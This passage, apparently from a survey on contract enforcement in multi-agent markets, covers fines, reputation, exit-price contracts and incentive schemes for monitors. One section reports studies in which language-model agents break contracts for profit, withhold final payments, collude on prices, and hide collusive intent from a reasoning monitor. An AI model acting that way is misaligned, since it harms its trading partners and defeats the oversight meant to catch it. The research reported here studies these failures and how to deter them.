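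The standard of proof affects both limits. The next table uses the sensors from the earlier example, each of which raises an alarm for 90% of breaches and 5% of proper deliveries. It assumes that the policing agent checks every delivery, so *p* no longer depends on complaints.

| Evidence required for a verdict | *p* | *q* | Smallest fine that deters | Average cost to an honest provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
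| An alarm from either of two sensors | 0.990 | 0.098 | 22.4 | 2.18 |
| An alarm from the only sensor | 0.900 | 0.050 | 23.5 | 1.18 |
| Alarms from both of two sensors | 0.810 | 0.003 | 24.8 | 0.06 |
| Alarms from at least two of three sensors | 0.972 | 0.007 | 20.7 | 0.15 |

With two sensors, accepting an alarm from either one allows a slightly smaller fine than requiring alarms from both, but it costs honest providers about 35 times as much. A market operator who wants honest providers to join therefore has a financial reason to require strong evidence, even without giving special moral weight to wrongful verdicts. In a related argument about criminal courts, Rizzolli and Saraceno show that deterrence and economic costs alone can explain a high standard of evidence.

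### Who receives the penalty

A sanction need not be a fine. The main types differ in who benefits and in how an offender can avoid them.

| Sanction | What the offender loses | Who receives it | How the offender may avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | Money | The market | By keeping its money out of reach |
| Compensation | Money | The injured party | By keeping its money out of reach |
| Lower reputation | Some future business | Nobody directly, though rivals may gain customers | By taking a new identity |
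| Exclusion | All future business in the market | Nobody directly, though rivals may gain customers | By taking a new identity |

Compensation gives injured parties a reason to complain. Polinsky and Shavell suggest that this may be why the law leaves most contract enforcement to the victims, who already know who broke the contract. If compensation raised the complaint rate from 80% to 95%, *p* would rise to about 0.6 and the necessary sanction would fall from 44.4 to 36.4. But compensation can attract false complaints. If these raised *q* from 0.05 to 0.15, the necessary sanction would return to 44.4.

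The amount that compensates a victim is rarely the amount needed to deter a breach. A lost 50 when the provider dropped it. At *p* = 0.5, ordering the provider to pay A 50 is enough to deter the breach. At *p* = 0.2, deterrence requires 133.3. If A received all of that, it would profit by 83.3 from the breach and might try to provoke one. The market could give A the first 50 and keep the rest as a fine.

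Even when awards cover the full loss, victims are undercompensated on average, because some breaches never lead to an award. If only half of breaches lead to an award, a customer that loses 50 to each breach recovers an average of 25 per breach.

Exclusion costs an agent its future profits. Suppose a provider earns 5 per contract and, after each one, has a 90% chance of getting another. Its expected future profit is 5 × 0.9/0.1 = 45, which seems just enough to replace the fine of 44.4. But if the market also wrongly excludes honest providers 5% of the time, an honest provider can expect fewer contracts, and its future profit falls to

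$$\frac{0.9 \times 5}{1 - 0.9 \times 0.95} \approx 31$$

Losing 31 is not enough to deter a breach worth 20 at *p* = 0.5. The provider would have to earn about 7.2 per contract for the threat of exclusion alone to deter the breach. Exclusion also does not deter a provider that is about to leave the market, and it deprives customers of a supplier that may have failed only once.

### Verdicts and reputation in CONOISE-G

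The CONOISE-G policing agent reports its verdicts to the trust component, so a breach lowers a provider's reputation in addition to any corrective action the contract provides for. The manager of the virtual organisation can also replace the provider by inviting new bids for its part of the service.

The verdict does the provider little harm if only one customer hears about it. Patel and colleagues therefore use reputation brokers, agents that collect other agents' records of their dealings and share them on request, so that an agent can ask about a provider it has never dealt with.

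The answer may be mistaken or malicious, so the market's trust model, TRAVOS, adjusts it. TRAVOS compares a source's past opinions with how the providers concerned later behaved, and estimates how likely a new opinion is to be accurate. The lower the estimate, the further TRAVOS moves the opinion towards its starting assumption that all kinds of behaviour are equally probable. An opinion with no chance of being accurate has no effect. This protects providers from false reports, but it also weakens true reports from sources with a poor record.

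The cost of a guilty verdict depends on the length of the provider's record. Take the provider with 18 successes and two failures, and suppose customers pay 60 times its trust rating. Its rating becomes 19/21 if it keeps its next contract and 18/21 if the policing agent finds it in breach. The lower rating reduces the price of the following contract by about 2.9. Each later success narrows the gap between the two ratings, so the total loss takes 23 contracts after the verdict to reach 44.4.

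For a provider with 180 successes and 20 failures, which has the same rating of 0.90, it takes about 220 contracts. A simple average therefore penalizes the most established providers least for one more failure. Giving recent contracts more weight would increase the penalty but also let the provider recover sooner.

### Escaping under a new name

A provider can abandon a bad reputation by registering again. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) examines this problem with a game between randomly matched players. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the partner loses 1.

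With permanent identities, players can punish a cheater by cheating it in the next round. The cheater gains 1 now but loses 2 in the next round, because it gets −1 instead of 1. This deters cheating if players have at least an even chance of staying for another round. If changing identity is free, a player can cheat, return under a new name and be trusted as much as any other newcomer.

One solution is for established players to treat newcomers badly for a while. A cheat that changes its name has to go through this period again, but every honest newcomer has to go through it too. Friedman and Resnick prove that if there are a few malicious players or occasional mistakes, no stable arrangement in a large population does much better. Players could in theory trust newcomers and all stop cooperating after a single offence, but one mistake would then end cooperation for everyone.

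In a market, the cost of a new identity limits how much reputation or exclusion can deter. If registering costs 10 and a newcomer loses 20 in worse prices before customers trust it, no agent will accept a loss of more than 30 to keep its old name, but deterring the provider in the example takes a loss of at least 44.4. Raising the registration fee to 25 would be enough, but it would keep out honest agents that expected to earn less than the fee. A deposit is easier on honest agents because they eventually get it back.

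Friedman and Resnick propose a certificate that gives each person a single name in a given market without revealing who they are. The person can't replace the name, so a bad record stays with them. For software agents, the certificate would have to belong to the agent's owner, because an owner can easily start another copy of an excluded program.

### Paying to leave

An agent has to hide or defend a breach only because the contract forbids leaving. Sandholm and Lesser (2001), in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*, propose contracts that let either party leave at any time by paying the other a price agreed in advance. A levelled-commitment contract specifies the work, its price, and an exit price for each party. Higher exit prices bind the parties more firmly.

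With an exit price, nobody has to verify why an agent left. The parties could instead list the events that would release them, but there may be too many to list, and if only one party can observe an event, that party may lie about whether it happened.

In their main example, a buyer wants a task done and a supplier can do it. Neither knows yet what other offers it will receive. The buyer expects to find another supplier for between 0 and 100, and the supplier expects another buyer to offer between 0 and 110, with every amount in each range equally likely. By waiting, the buyer could get the task done for 50 on average, and the supplier could earn 55. No fixed price suits both, since the supplier wants at least 55 and the buyer will pay at most 50.

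Suppose a buyer and a supplier agree on a price of 52.5, and the buyer must pay 30 to leave the contract while the supplier must pay 20. The supplier must announce first whether it will leave. The results below are averages.

| | Without a contract | With the levelled-commitment contract |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's cost | 50 | about 45.8 |
| Supplier's income | 55 | about 61.7 |

When a contract lets either party leave by paying the other a set price, both benefit because each can accept an unusually good outside offer, and the other is paid when that happens. Sandholm and Lesser prove that if outside offers stay within known limits, such contracts need never be worse than binding ones, because the parties can set the exit prices so high that neither leaves.

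The parties do not always leave when they should. If the supplier receives an outside offer of 80, it could leave, pay 20 and keep 60, which is more than the 52.5 it would earn by staying. But if the supplier says it is staying, there is a 22.5% chance that the buyer has found an offer below 22.5 and will then leave itself. The supplier would then receive the buyer's 30 and still be free to take the 80. Staying is therefore worth

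$$0.225 \times (80+30) + 0.775 \times 52.5 \approx 65.4$$

so the supplier stays. It leaves only for offers above about 87.0, although any offer above 72.5 would cover the contract price and the exit price. If the buyer then stays too, the supplier does worse than if it had left.

The buyer has no reason to wait, because it decides second and already knows whether the supplier has left. If the supplier has stayed, the buyer can compare its own offer directly with the cost of staying. When both parties decide at the same time, each has some reason to hold back from leaving. They hold back least if neither pays when both leave, but Sandholm and Lesser prefer that the parties take turns in practice, because the second decision is simple and the outcome is easier to predict.

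Without a trusted third party, each side would want to announce its decision last. One proposed solution is for both sides to send their decisions encrypted and reveal the keys only after both messages have arrived. Another proposal is to raise exit prices over time, because one agent's exit can lead another to abandon a different contract, and such a chain might otherwise continue indefinitely.

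The example assumes that the abandoned party can still take its outside offer. A customer that has already resold the service, as A had, may find only a late and expensive replacement. Sandholm and Lesser recognise that an agent may refuse a levelled-commitment contract if its alternatives would get much worse after signing.

### When to put a price on a breach

A fixed exit price works best when the parties can estimate the loss in advance and the party that receives the payment bears the whole loss. A would lose 50 if the provider left, so an exit price of 50 would stop the provider from leaving for a gain of 20. If B offered enough for the provider to gain 70, the provider would leave, pay A 50 and keep 20, and A would break even. An exit price of 100 would stop the provider from leaving even then, unless A agreed to release it for between 50 and 70.

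The agents that dropped customer c3 in the earlier scheduling example faced a similar price. They gained 8 before paying a penalty of 5. Dropping c3 made the agents and c3 better off as a group only if c3 lost less than 8.

By the same principle, it is better to base the fine on the harm when the policing agent does not know how much an offender might gain. In Polinsky and Shavell's simplest model, every offender pays, and a fine equal to the harm makes people commit a harmful act only if they gain more than others lose. When there are missed breaches and wrongful verdicts, the deterrence condition raises the fine to the harm divided by *p* − *q*. For A's loss of 50, that is 50/0.45, or about 111. A fine of 44.4 would deter the breach that gains 20 but not one that gains 30, even though A's loss would still exceed the gain.

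An exit price agreed in advance also encourages A to limit its losses. If A could spend 5 on a backup that would cut its loss from 50 to 20, it would have no reason to do so under a rule that always repaid its actual loss. With a fixed payment of 50, A would keep whatever it saved.

Some breaches should be deterred altogether. A provider that takes A's 60 and delivers nothing gains only what A loses, so the breach creates no value that could justify it. An exit price is also a poor substitute for a rule that protects outsiders. A service site that uses a banned supplier might pay the manufacturer, but the airline and its passengers would bear any extra risk.

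Even where an exit price is suitable, the market still needs a sanction for agents that leave without paying it. A provider that stops work without notice faces an expected sanction of *ps*, so it will announce its exit only if the exit price is no higher than that. With *p* = 0.5, an exit price of 50 requires a sanction of at least 100. If *q* is 0.05, that sanction costs an honest provider 5 on average, which would use up the whole profit in the earlier example. If early notice let A find a replacement and cut its loss to 30, the exit price could fall to 30 and the sanction to 60, which would reduce the average cost to an honest provider to 3.

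## What sanctions do to simulated and learning agents

Calculating the right fine in a market requires knowing what its agents stand to gain and how much risk they will accept. In *Adaptive Deterrence Sanctions in a Normative Framework* (2009), Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira simulated an institution that adjusts its fines over time without knowing either.

### Fines that adjust themselves

In one of the simplest contracts, one party performs and then the other does, as when a customer pays and a provider delivers. Performing costs each party 10 and is worth 12 to the other. Once the customer has paid, the provider can save 10 by not delivering.

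Two traits, each between 0 and 1, determine what an agent does. It signs if its risk tolerance *R* is high enough for the largest fine *F* that it could face in its role:

$$F \le 10 \cdot \frac{R}{1-R}$$

It then keeps an obligation if its social awareness *S* is high enough to outweigh what it would gain from a breach:

$$\text{gain from breach} \le 10 \cdot \frac{S}{1-S}$$

The provider's gain is 10 − *F*. If both traits vary evenly across the population, the formulas give these results for the provider's role:

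| Fine | Agents that refuse to sign | Signers that fail to deliver |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 5 | 33% | 33% |
| 8 | 44% | 17% |
| 10 | 50% | 0% |

All fines start at zero. After each step, the institution raises the fine for an obligation by 0.1 if too many agents broke it, and otherwise lowers it by 0.01. With *N* agents in the market, *x* of which had to decide whether to keep the obligation, the number of breaches it tolerates is

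$$0.1\,N\left(\frac{2}{1+e^{-5x/N}} - 1\right)$$

Lopes Cardoso and Oliveira describe 0.1 as the highest share of breaches that the system should accept as normal. But it is a share of the whole market, so the rule is more lenient when few agents face the obligation. In a market of 10,000 agents, the rule allows 987 breaches, or about 10%, if all of them face the obligation. If only 1,000 do, it allows 245, or nearly a quarter of those 1,000.

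The simulation had 10,000 agents and ran for 1,000 steps. For every reported contract and decision rule, the fines stabilised at a level that kept breaches within the tolerated number. With most decision rules, the number of contracts hardly fell, probably because an agent that refused one role could later get the other, which often carried a smaller fine.

Agents signed fewer contracts when they searched the whole contract and assumed their partner was as selfish as they were. At first these agents broke even the opening obligation because they expected nothing in return, although the simulated partners always performed. One contract also contained a follow-up duty for each failure. Once the fines for neglecting those duties were high enough, the agents stopped breaking the main obligations, and the fines on them fell to zero.

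In his thesis, Lopes Cardoso varied the mix of agents. Fines rose when agents cared less about others. When agents were more averse to risk, the highest fines fell and fines on other obligations rose. The system failed when most agents scored about 0.1 on both risk tolerance and social awareness. By the formulas above, an agent with a risk tolerance of 0.1 won't sign the simple contract if the fine is over 1.1, but an agent with a social awareness of 0.1 won't deliver unless the fine is at least 8.9. No single fine can therefore make an agent with both scores sign and then deliver.

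The simulation tests whether a simple rule can find a workable fine for an unknown population of agents. The agents do not learn, and their formula makes them less likely to break a contract as the fine rises, so the results could hardly have shown that fines fail to deter.

The institution also detects every breach, at no cost, and takes the fine from a deposit. If it detected only half of them, twice as many could occur before the fine rose, and agents would pay on average only half the fine per breach. If agents became better at hiding breaches, the rule would lower the fine.

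### Contracts in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Selfish learners often settle into behaviour that leaves all of them worse off. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) let such agents sign contracts that transfer reward between them depending on what they do. One agent proposes a contract, which takes effect only if all the others accept, and the environment then makes the transfers.

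The first example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Under the contract, a defector pays the other player 1.5. The table shows one player's reward.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, no contract | −1 | −3 |
| Defect, no contract | 0 | −2 |
| Cooperate, with the contract | −1 | −1.5 |
| Defect, with the contract | −1.5 | −2 |

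Without the contract, a player gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other does, but with it, a player gains 0.5 by cooperating. Any payment above 1 would make cooperating the better choice. Both players accept the contract because they expect to get −1 each instead of −2.

Christoffersen and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Selfish agents that act rationally at every stage will achieve the highest possible total reward if every agent can observe everything, one agent proposes the contract, and the range of possible contracts is wide enough. The proposer may keep the entire gain, leaving the others no better off than without a contract. If two or more agents can propose contracts, the total may be lower.

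They then trained groups of two, four and eight agents on five games:

| Game | Temptation | Contract |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Defect while others cooperate | A defector pays the others |
| Public goods | Keep money while others invest | An agent pays for whatever it does not invest |
| Harvest | Pick apples before they can spread | An agent pays for picking where few apples are left |
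| Cleanup | Eat apples while others clean the river | The others pay for each piece of waste an agent removes |
| Emergency Merge | Drive ahead of an ambulance | The ambulance pays cars that stay behind it, and cars ahead pay the ambulance |

The experiments compared contracts with three alternatives: training each agent separately, letting agents give each other gifts of reward without a contract, and training a single controller to run all the agents. In the prisoner's dilemma with eight agents, each agent gets 8 if all cooperate and 1 if all defect, for totals of 64 and 8. Agents with contracts reached the maximum at all three group sizes. Agents trained separately did far worse, and gifts did not solve the problem, because an agent could take a gift and still defect.

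The more complex games needed a different training method. With ordinary training, the proposer had to choose among contracts before the agents had learned how to behave under them, and in Cleanup with four or eight agents it often settled on a poor one. Christoffersen and colleagues therefore trained the agents under random contracts first, then let them learn which contracts to propose and accept.

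With this method, contracts produced more total reward than separate training or gifts in almost all versions of the three complex games, and at least matched the single controller. The exception was Harvest with two agents, where the agents had so much room that they rarely got in each other's way, and separate training did best. In the public goods game, the new method did worse than ordinary training with contracts.

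These gains come from a setting with, in the paper's words, "no concept of 'breaking' a contract". An agent can choose any action, but it can't avoid the payment the contract attaches to that action. The environment records how many apples were near the one an agent picked and who removed each piece of waste. In a market, somebody would have to establish those facts, and the agent claiming payment for cleaning would often be the main witness. Agents in these games also never dispute the meaning of a clause or run out of money.

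In the prisoner's dilemma, the sanction's effect depends on how often defections are detected. If the environment detected only half of them, a defector would expect to pay 0.75 instead of 1.5. That is less than the 1 it gains by defecting, so both players would defect again. The payment would have to exceed 2 to restore cooperation.

Christoffersen and colleagues show that a simpler contract works without full observation if the resulting state of the world always shows who departed from the agreed behaviour. The lost text message would not meet this condition, because it had several possible causes.

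Later work has mostly improved the learning methods. *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* is one of two papers from 2024 in which a principal, the party that sets incentives, designs contracts for agents that learn. It proves that its training procedure reaches a stable outcome, and adds small extra payments to discourage deviations when the agents' estimates are slightly wrong. It does not cover settings in which agents observe different things, which it leaves for future research.

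*Algorithmic Contract Design with Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) offers a search method that chooses which contracts to try when looking for a good one. To evaluate each contract, the designer has to train all the agents under it, which takes more computation as their number grows. The method does not give the principal a way to prove a breach that it did not see.

### Language models that break agreements

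Agents built on language models already have habits from training, so an experimenter can observe whether they keep a promise without first teaching them the game. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* tested this with two copies of the same model on a board of coloured squares. Each move uses a chip of the square's colour. One player starts with red chips and the other with blue, so each may promise to provide chips for some of the other's later moves. Across six models, players failed to keep an average of 32% of these promises.

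| Model | Promised payments not made | Joint reward, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 1% | 0.91 |
| LLaMA Maverick | 13% | 0.97 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23% | 0.72 |
| Qwen-3-235B | 39% | 0.66 |
| LLaMA Scout | 53% | 0.84 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 94% | 0.52 |

Some players may have broken promises only because they ran out of chips. Breach and cooperation also need separate measures, because in the table LLaMA Scout broke more than half of its promises, but its pairs earned more than those of GPT-4.1, which broke less than a quarter.

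The players could then negotiate a contract that transferred the chips automatically and gave a score of zero to a player that had none left to transfer. The average joint reward rose from 0.77 to 0.89. This is a gain in cooperation but little evidence of honesty, because players under this contract can't withhold chips they still have. On boards where only one player could reach the goal alone, the weaker player's reward rose by 68%, while the stronger player's did not change significantly.

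Players sometimes did worse than with no contract when the contract was in ordinary language and another model decided which moves it covered. On boards where each player needed two chips from the other, both reached the goal in 46% of games with such a contract, 61% with no contract and 79% with a structured contract. Both kinds of contract covered only about 2.6 of the four moves that the players needed help with. Players with the ordinary-language contract proposed and accepted fewer additional trades, often saying that the contract already covered those trades. Enforcing an incomplete contract can therefore leave agents worse off if they rely on it.

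The best evidence on breach itself comes from simulated supply contracts. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol act as customer or supplier in a catering business for 11 weeks. They gave the models 180 prepared contracts and told them to maximise their own profit or value. In the main comparison, the other party was a program that kept the contract until the model broke it and then stopped cooperating.

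The models broke the contract first in 16% to 90% of games against partners that complied. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest rate when it played the customer, typically withholding the last payment after receiving all the goods. By then its partner had nothing left to withhold, so the threat to stop cooperating no longer mattered. A deposit or an outside sanction would be most useful at this point.

The results for suppliers show what the models gained:

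| Supplier | Games in which it broke the contract first | Profit | Profit without gains from periods in breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.7% | 53.9 | 41.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 28.9% | 54.7 | 44.9 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 16.1% | 40.7 | 39.5 |
| Program that tries to comply | 2.8% | 49.0 | 49.0 |

Claude and GPT earned more than the compliant program only because of the periods when they broke the contract. The program's 2.8% breach rate came from bad luck, since ingredients could spoil or fail to arrive. The models' rates were much higher and stayed high even for contracts that a supplier could fulfil 95% of the time, so difficulty does not explain them.

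In a preliminary analysis of the models' reasoning, Sajja and colleagues classified 93.6% of customer breaches as deliberate, but only 55.6% of supplier breaches. In one case, Claude Opus 5 delivered as agreed until the remaining payments no longer covered its ingredient costs, then stopped because losing the payments was cheaper than delivering. The agents that dropped customer c3 in the scheduling example did so for a similar reason.

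### Written rules and enforced penalties

Sajja and colleagues also tried adding a sentence to the models' instructions that either told the model not to break the contract first or described incentives such as repeated dealings with the same partner. The breach rate fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%. No model paid a fine in any of these versions, so this result concerns instructions rather than sanctions.

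When the models received both instructions, their results as customers fell towards those of the compliant program, and as suppliers they did substantially worse than it. An owner that wants the extra profit has good reason to leave such an instruction out, and the other party normally can't check whether it was included.

A written rule failed in a different setting in *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), which simulated markets where two language-model firms repeatedly decide how much of several goods to produce. The firms can raise prices by dividing the market, each specialising in different goods. Such collusion breaches a market rule that neither firm had signed as a contract.

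The researchers compared three arrangements, with 90 runs of each across six pairings of models:

| Arrangement | Severe collusion |
|---|---|
| No rule | 50% of runs |
| Written prohibition in the firms' instructions | No reliable improvement |
| Published rules with enforced sanctions | 5.6% of runs |

In the third arrangement, one program looks for signs of collusion in public market data and another applies the sanctions that the published rules prescribe. The rules also specify how a firm can return to good standing. The programs do not alter the firms' decisions, so the change came from how the models responded. But the firms both faced penalties and received more information about the rules, and the comparison does not separate the two effects.

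The results may differ from those of the catering experiment because the breach there was easier to recognize. Withholding a payment clearly breaks the contract, but two firms can gradually divide a market without making any single decision that obviously violates a prohibition, particularly if each step is profitable.

Enforced fines do not always work either. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) describes simulated firms that set prices using DeepSeek-R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering. The firms tended to keep prices high even when instructed not to collude. Fines from another language model, called a Warden, generally had only a minor effect.

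The two experiments use different models, markets and methods of detection, so they do not show that one kind of monitor is better than the other. Under the deterrence condition, fines can fail because they are too small, because too few breaches are fined, or because innocent firms are fined too. An experiment that measures only whether fines reduced collusion can't distinguish these causes. It would have to vary the size of the fine and the chance of detection separately.

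Both markets also run for many rounds, so a firm that pays a fine has time to change its behaviour. Ye and Tan's objection that most language-model agents exist for only one task still applies outside such experiments. A fine on a short-lived agent can work only through its owner, who may write different instructions for the next agent.

Even less is known about how reputational sanctions affect agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that trading partners lower an offender's standing in proportion to the breach and restore it after the offender makes amends. It notes that language models may respond to disapproval because they learned from human text, but that nobody knows whether disapproval from other agents changes how they later behave. It also suggests that the effect may differ between an agent that directs others and one created for a single task.

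### Few tests of hidden breaches

Very few studies test what agents do when they can hide a breach. In the catering experiment, both parties see every payment and delivery. On the coloured board, a player learns at once that its partner has not paid. The market experiment with enforced sanctions uses public data to detect and measure collusion, so collusion that left no trace in the data would be neither detected nor measured.

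The DeepSeek-R1 study comes closest. It steered the model towards extreme collusion or strong competition, and another language model could not detect the difference from the model's written reasoning. A policing agent therefore can't assume that a model's stated reasons will reveal its intentions. But the prices remained visible, so the study did not test hidden acts.

The catering simulation would need only a few changes to test hidden acts. Only the supplier knows how much of its stock has spoiled, but it can't give a false excuse because the parties can't communicate after they sign. Researchers could let the supplier blame spoilage for a missed delivery and let the customer pay to inspect the stock. By varying the price and accuracy of the inspection, they could measure how often suppliers lie, how often customers pay to find out, and how large a fine is needed to make suppliers deliver.

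## Who monitors, and why they would do it honestly

A market can't fine a supplier for lying about its stock unless somebody checks the stock. The supplier could report on itself, the customer could inspect, other traders could inspect for a reward, or the market could send its own inspector. Each sees different things, and each could gain by lying.

### Four possible observers

The agent that notices a breach need not be the one that punishes it. Balke (2009), in *A Taxonomy for Ensuring Institutional Compliance in Utility Computing*, classifies enforcement by who does each job, and Criado, Argente and colleagues, in *Norm enforceability in Electronic Institutions*, summarise the options. An agent may watch and sanction itself. An injured party may notice the breach and either punish the offender or take the case to a judge. When outsiders watch, the community as a whole or an official body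 may punish the offender.

| Observer | What it sees | What it costs | How it might cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | Its own actions and records | Very little | Hide a breach or alter its logs |
| The injured party | What it received, but often not why it went wrong | Little, until it has to prove a breach | Invent a complaint, or sell its silence |
| Other agents | Whatever they happen to see or agree to check | Effort for each check, and usually a reward | Skip the check, accuse a rival or take a bribe |
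| A central authority | Whatever its sensors and the parties' reports cover | Sensors and computing for the whole market | Favour large customers, or convict too readily if it keeps the fines |

An agent that breaks a contract for profit won't penalize itself, although its logs may be the best evidence available. An injured party can act quickly, for instance by withholding payment, but it is then ruling on a dispute in which it has a stake. In CONOISE-G, a member makes the complaint and the policing agent rules on it.

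In the 2026 market experiment with enforced sanctions, central programs both detected breaches and imposed the sanctions. With this arrangement, traders don't have to watch one another, but they must all trust whoever runs the programs. The Agent2Agent protocol's agent cards do not assign either task to anyone.

### Waiting for complaints

Patel and colleagues made the CONOISE-G policing agent wait for complaints because watching everything would not scale to a large, open market. In earlier examples, there were 20 breaches in 1,000 deliveries, customers complained about 80% of breaches, and half of all complaints were justified. Combined, these figures give 32 complaints, 16 of them justified. If each investigation costs 10, investigating them all costs 320. Watching every delivery at 1 each would cost 1,000. Even if watching settled every case without further investigation, the extra 680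 would be worth paying only if the four unreported breaches did at least 170 of harm each.

A separate agent in the market, the quality-of-service consultant, monitors service levels continuously. It collects data from network sensors, compares them with the agreed levels, and alerts the manager of the virtual organisation when a service falls below its level or seems about to. The policing agent can also use the data as evidence.

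A network sensor can measure a frame rate, but it cannot detect whether a provider has the tickets it advertises. The design also assumes that quality is the same at every point between provider and customer, so it could miss a fault near the customer. In the prototype, the service levels that triggered an alert came from prepared simulations.

A system that relies on complaints misses breaches that go unnoticed or cost too much to prove, and also those that suit both parties to the contract. If a manufacturer and a service site quietly agreed to use the banned parts supplier, neither would complain, and the airline might never find out.

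Other breaches are discovered too late. Criado and colleagues give an example from mWater, a simulated market for water rights based on Spanish regulations. Suppose A sells B the right to draw water from June to August. They must register the sale within fifteen days, but a local rule leaves it to them to start the registration, and they never do. The market still treats A as the owner, so A sells the same right to C from August to October. C registers its purchase but finds no water in August because B is using it.

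C can negotiate with B or go to binding arbitration. In the example, C chooses arbitration and accuses B of taking water without a right to it. B produces its contract with A. The jury then discovers that A and B never registered their sale and that A sold the right twice, and it sanctions both agents.

A and B were in breach once the fifteen days ran out, but nobody had a reason to complain until August. If C had bought the right for a later period, the breach might have gone unnoticed. A market that blocked a right as soon as its owner sold it would have stopped the second sale before C paid. Criado and colleagues describe the case as a real loophole in Spain. Their grievance procedure requires every agent to have a unique identity, and they had not yet built the methods for weighing the parties' arguments.

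### The free-rider problem

Monitoring benefits agents that don't pay for it. Suppose one check on a provider costs 1 and improves the provider's behaviour by an amount worth 0.05 to each of its 100 customers. The check is worth 5 in total, but a customer that carries it out pays 1 and gets back only 0.05. Each customer therefore wants somebody else to do the check. The three customers with the same bad film stream had this problem when each waited for another to pay for the frame-rate check.

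The market operator could pay for monitoring, but it would have to recover the cost from its users. It could also pay monitors out of fines, but these bring in little if offenders can leave and return under a new name, and less as agents become more honest.

### Paying monitors in tokens

*Incentive-Compatible Mechanisms for Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2018) proposes a scheme that needs neither fines nor money from the operator. Agents post content, such as invitations to tender, on a shared website with rules about what may appear. They pay for posting with tokens, which have no other use.

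Suppose first that breaches are accidental and that a share *b* of submissions breaks the rules. With *b* = 0.2, each round goes as follows:

1. The system picks an agent at random to submit a posting. That agent pays one token to another agent, also picked at random.
2. Every other agent with fewer than *k* tokens volunteers to check the posting, and the system picks one of them at random.
3. The chosen monitor checks the posting, which costs it a small effort *α*.
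4. If the posting obeys the rules, it goes online and the monitor receives nothing.
5. If the posting breaks the rules, the system discards it. A randomly chosen agent with at least 1/*b* tokens, here 5, pays the monitor that amount.

The monitor finds a breach in one check out of five, so it earns an average of 0.2 × 5 = 1 token per check, enough for one posting. A posting is worth 1 to the agent that makes it, and *α* is less than 1, so checking is therefore worthwhile for an agent that would otherwise miss a chance to post. An agent that already has *k* tokens doesn't need to earn more, so it stops volunteering.

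The tokens pass between agents because the total has to stay constant. If the operator collected the fees and paid the rewards, a lucky run for the monitors would leave so many tokens in circulation that nobody would need to check, and an unlucky run would leave too few for agents to pay for posting.

But the random payments also help free riders. If every agent can afford to post, one that never checks still receives about one token for each chance it has to post, and it doesn't have to help pay rewards until it holds 5 tokens. By checking, an agent therefore gains only the postings it would have missed without the extra tokens, which may not be many.

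The main result is that, if there are enough agents and they care enough about the future, some threshold *k* gives an approximate equilibrium, in which no agent can gain more than a tiny amount by changing its behaviour alone. Agents then check every posting, so no accidental breach goes online. In another equilibrium, nobody ever checks and a single agent has no reason to start. The operator therefore has to announce the threshold and rely on enough agents to follow it.

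In simulations with at least 1,000 agents, an average of two tokens per agent and *k* = 5, the distribution of tokens stayed close to the predicted one. When it started out extremely uneven, it came close to the prediction after about five rounds per agent. These agents followed the threshold rule automatically, so the simulations test whether tokens circulate properly but not whether selfish agents would choose to check.

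The scheme also relies on strong assumptions. A check must reveal any breach, or at least have a known probability of revealing it. The monitor must be able to prove the breach with evidence that anyone can verify almost instantly. Every agent must be able to check every other agent's submissions. The rule must forbid a single action, and the system must be able to delay that action until after the check. *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Alechina, Halpern and colleagues, 2016) gives job bids and facility bookings as other suitable cases.

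In the CONOISE-G market, the scheme might catch a bid that offers tickets the provider doesn't have. It could not catch a provider that drops a customer for a better offer, because the provider submits nothing to check before the failure.

### Why some breaches have to remain

When breaches are deliberate, no equilibrium can eliminate them. If monitors caught every attempt, agents would stop trying. Monitors would then stop checking, because they earn tokens only when they find a breach, and agents would again benefit from breaking the rules.

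The 2018 scheme instead keeps breaches at a low, chosen rate. Suppose a posting that breaks the rules is worth *κ* = 2 to the agent and an acceptable one is worth 1. If the system checks a random half of all submissions, a bad posting is worth 0.5 × 2 = 1 on average, so the agent gains nothing by preferring it. In general, the system checks a share 1 − 1/*κ* of submissions.

The designer then picks a tolerable rate of bad submissions, *β*\*, and sets the reward at 1/*β*\* tokens. With *β*\* = 2%, the reward is 50. If the actual rate *β* drifts away from the target, the system changes how often it checks:

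$$P(\text{check}) = 1 - \frac{\beta^*}{\beta \kappa}$$

When 4% of submissions break the rules, the system checks 75% of all submissions. A bad posting is then worth only 0.5, so agents submit fewer bad postings. When the rate is 1%, the system checks none, and agents submit more of them. The rate settles at 2%, where the system checks half of all submissions, so about 1% of all submissions go online in breach of the rules.

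A designer can make *β*\* as small as it likes, but not zero. Lower breach rates make a monitor's income more erratic. At 2%, a monitor has a 36% chance of finding nothing in 50 checks, and at 0.1% it would need a reward of 1,000 tokens per breach to earn the same average income. The market could instead pay for every check, but it would then have to find out whether the monitor had really looked. It could do this by planting fake breaches for monitors to find.

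### False accusations

A monitor in the 2018 scheme gains nothing from a false accusation, because it has to produce proof. Alechina, Halpern and colleagues (2017), in *Incentivising Monitoring in Open Normative Systems*, consider rules that leave room for disagreement, such as Wikipedia's standards for articles. No monitor can prove its view, so a randomly chosen committee votes and each member's pay depends on whether the committee agrees with it. These are the payments when 5% of submissions are bad:

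| Member's vote | Committee agrees | Committee disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Nothing | Pays the submitter 1 token |
| Unacceptable | Receives about 19 tokens from the submitter | Pays the submitter 1 token |

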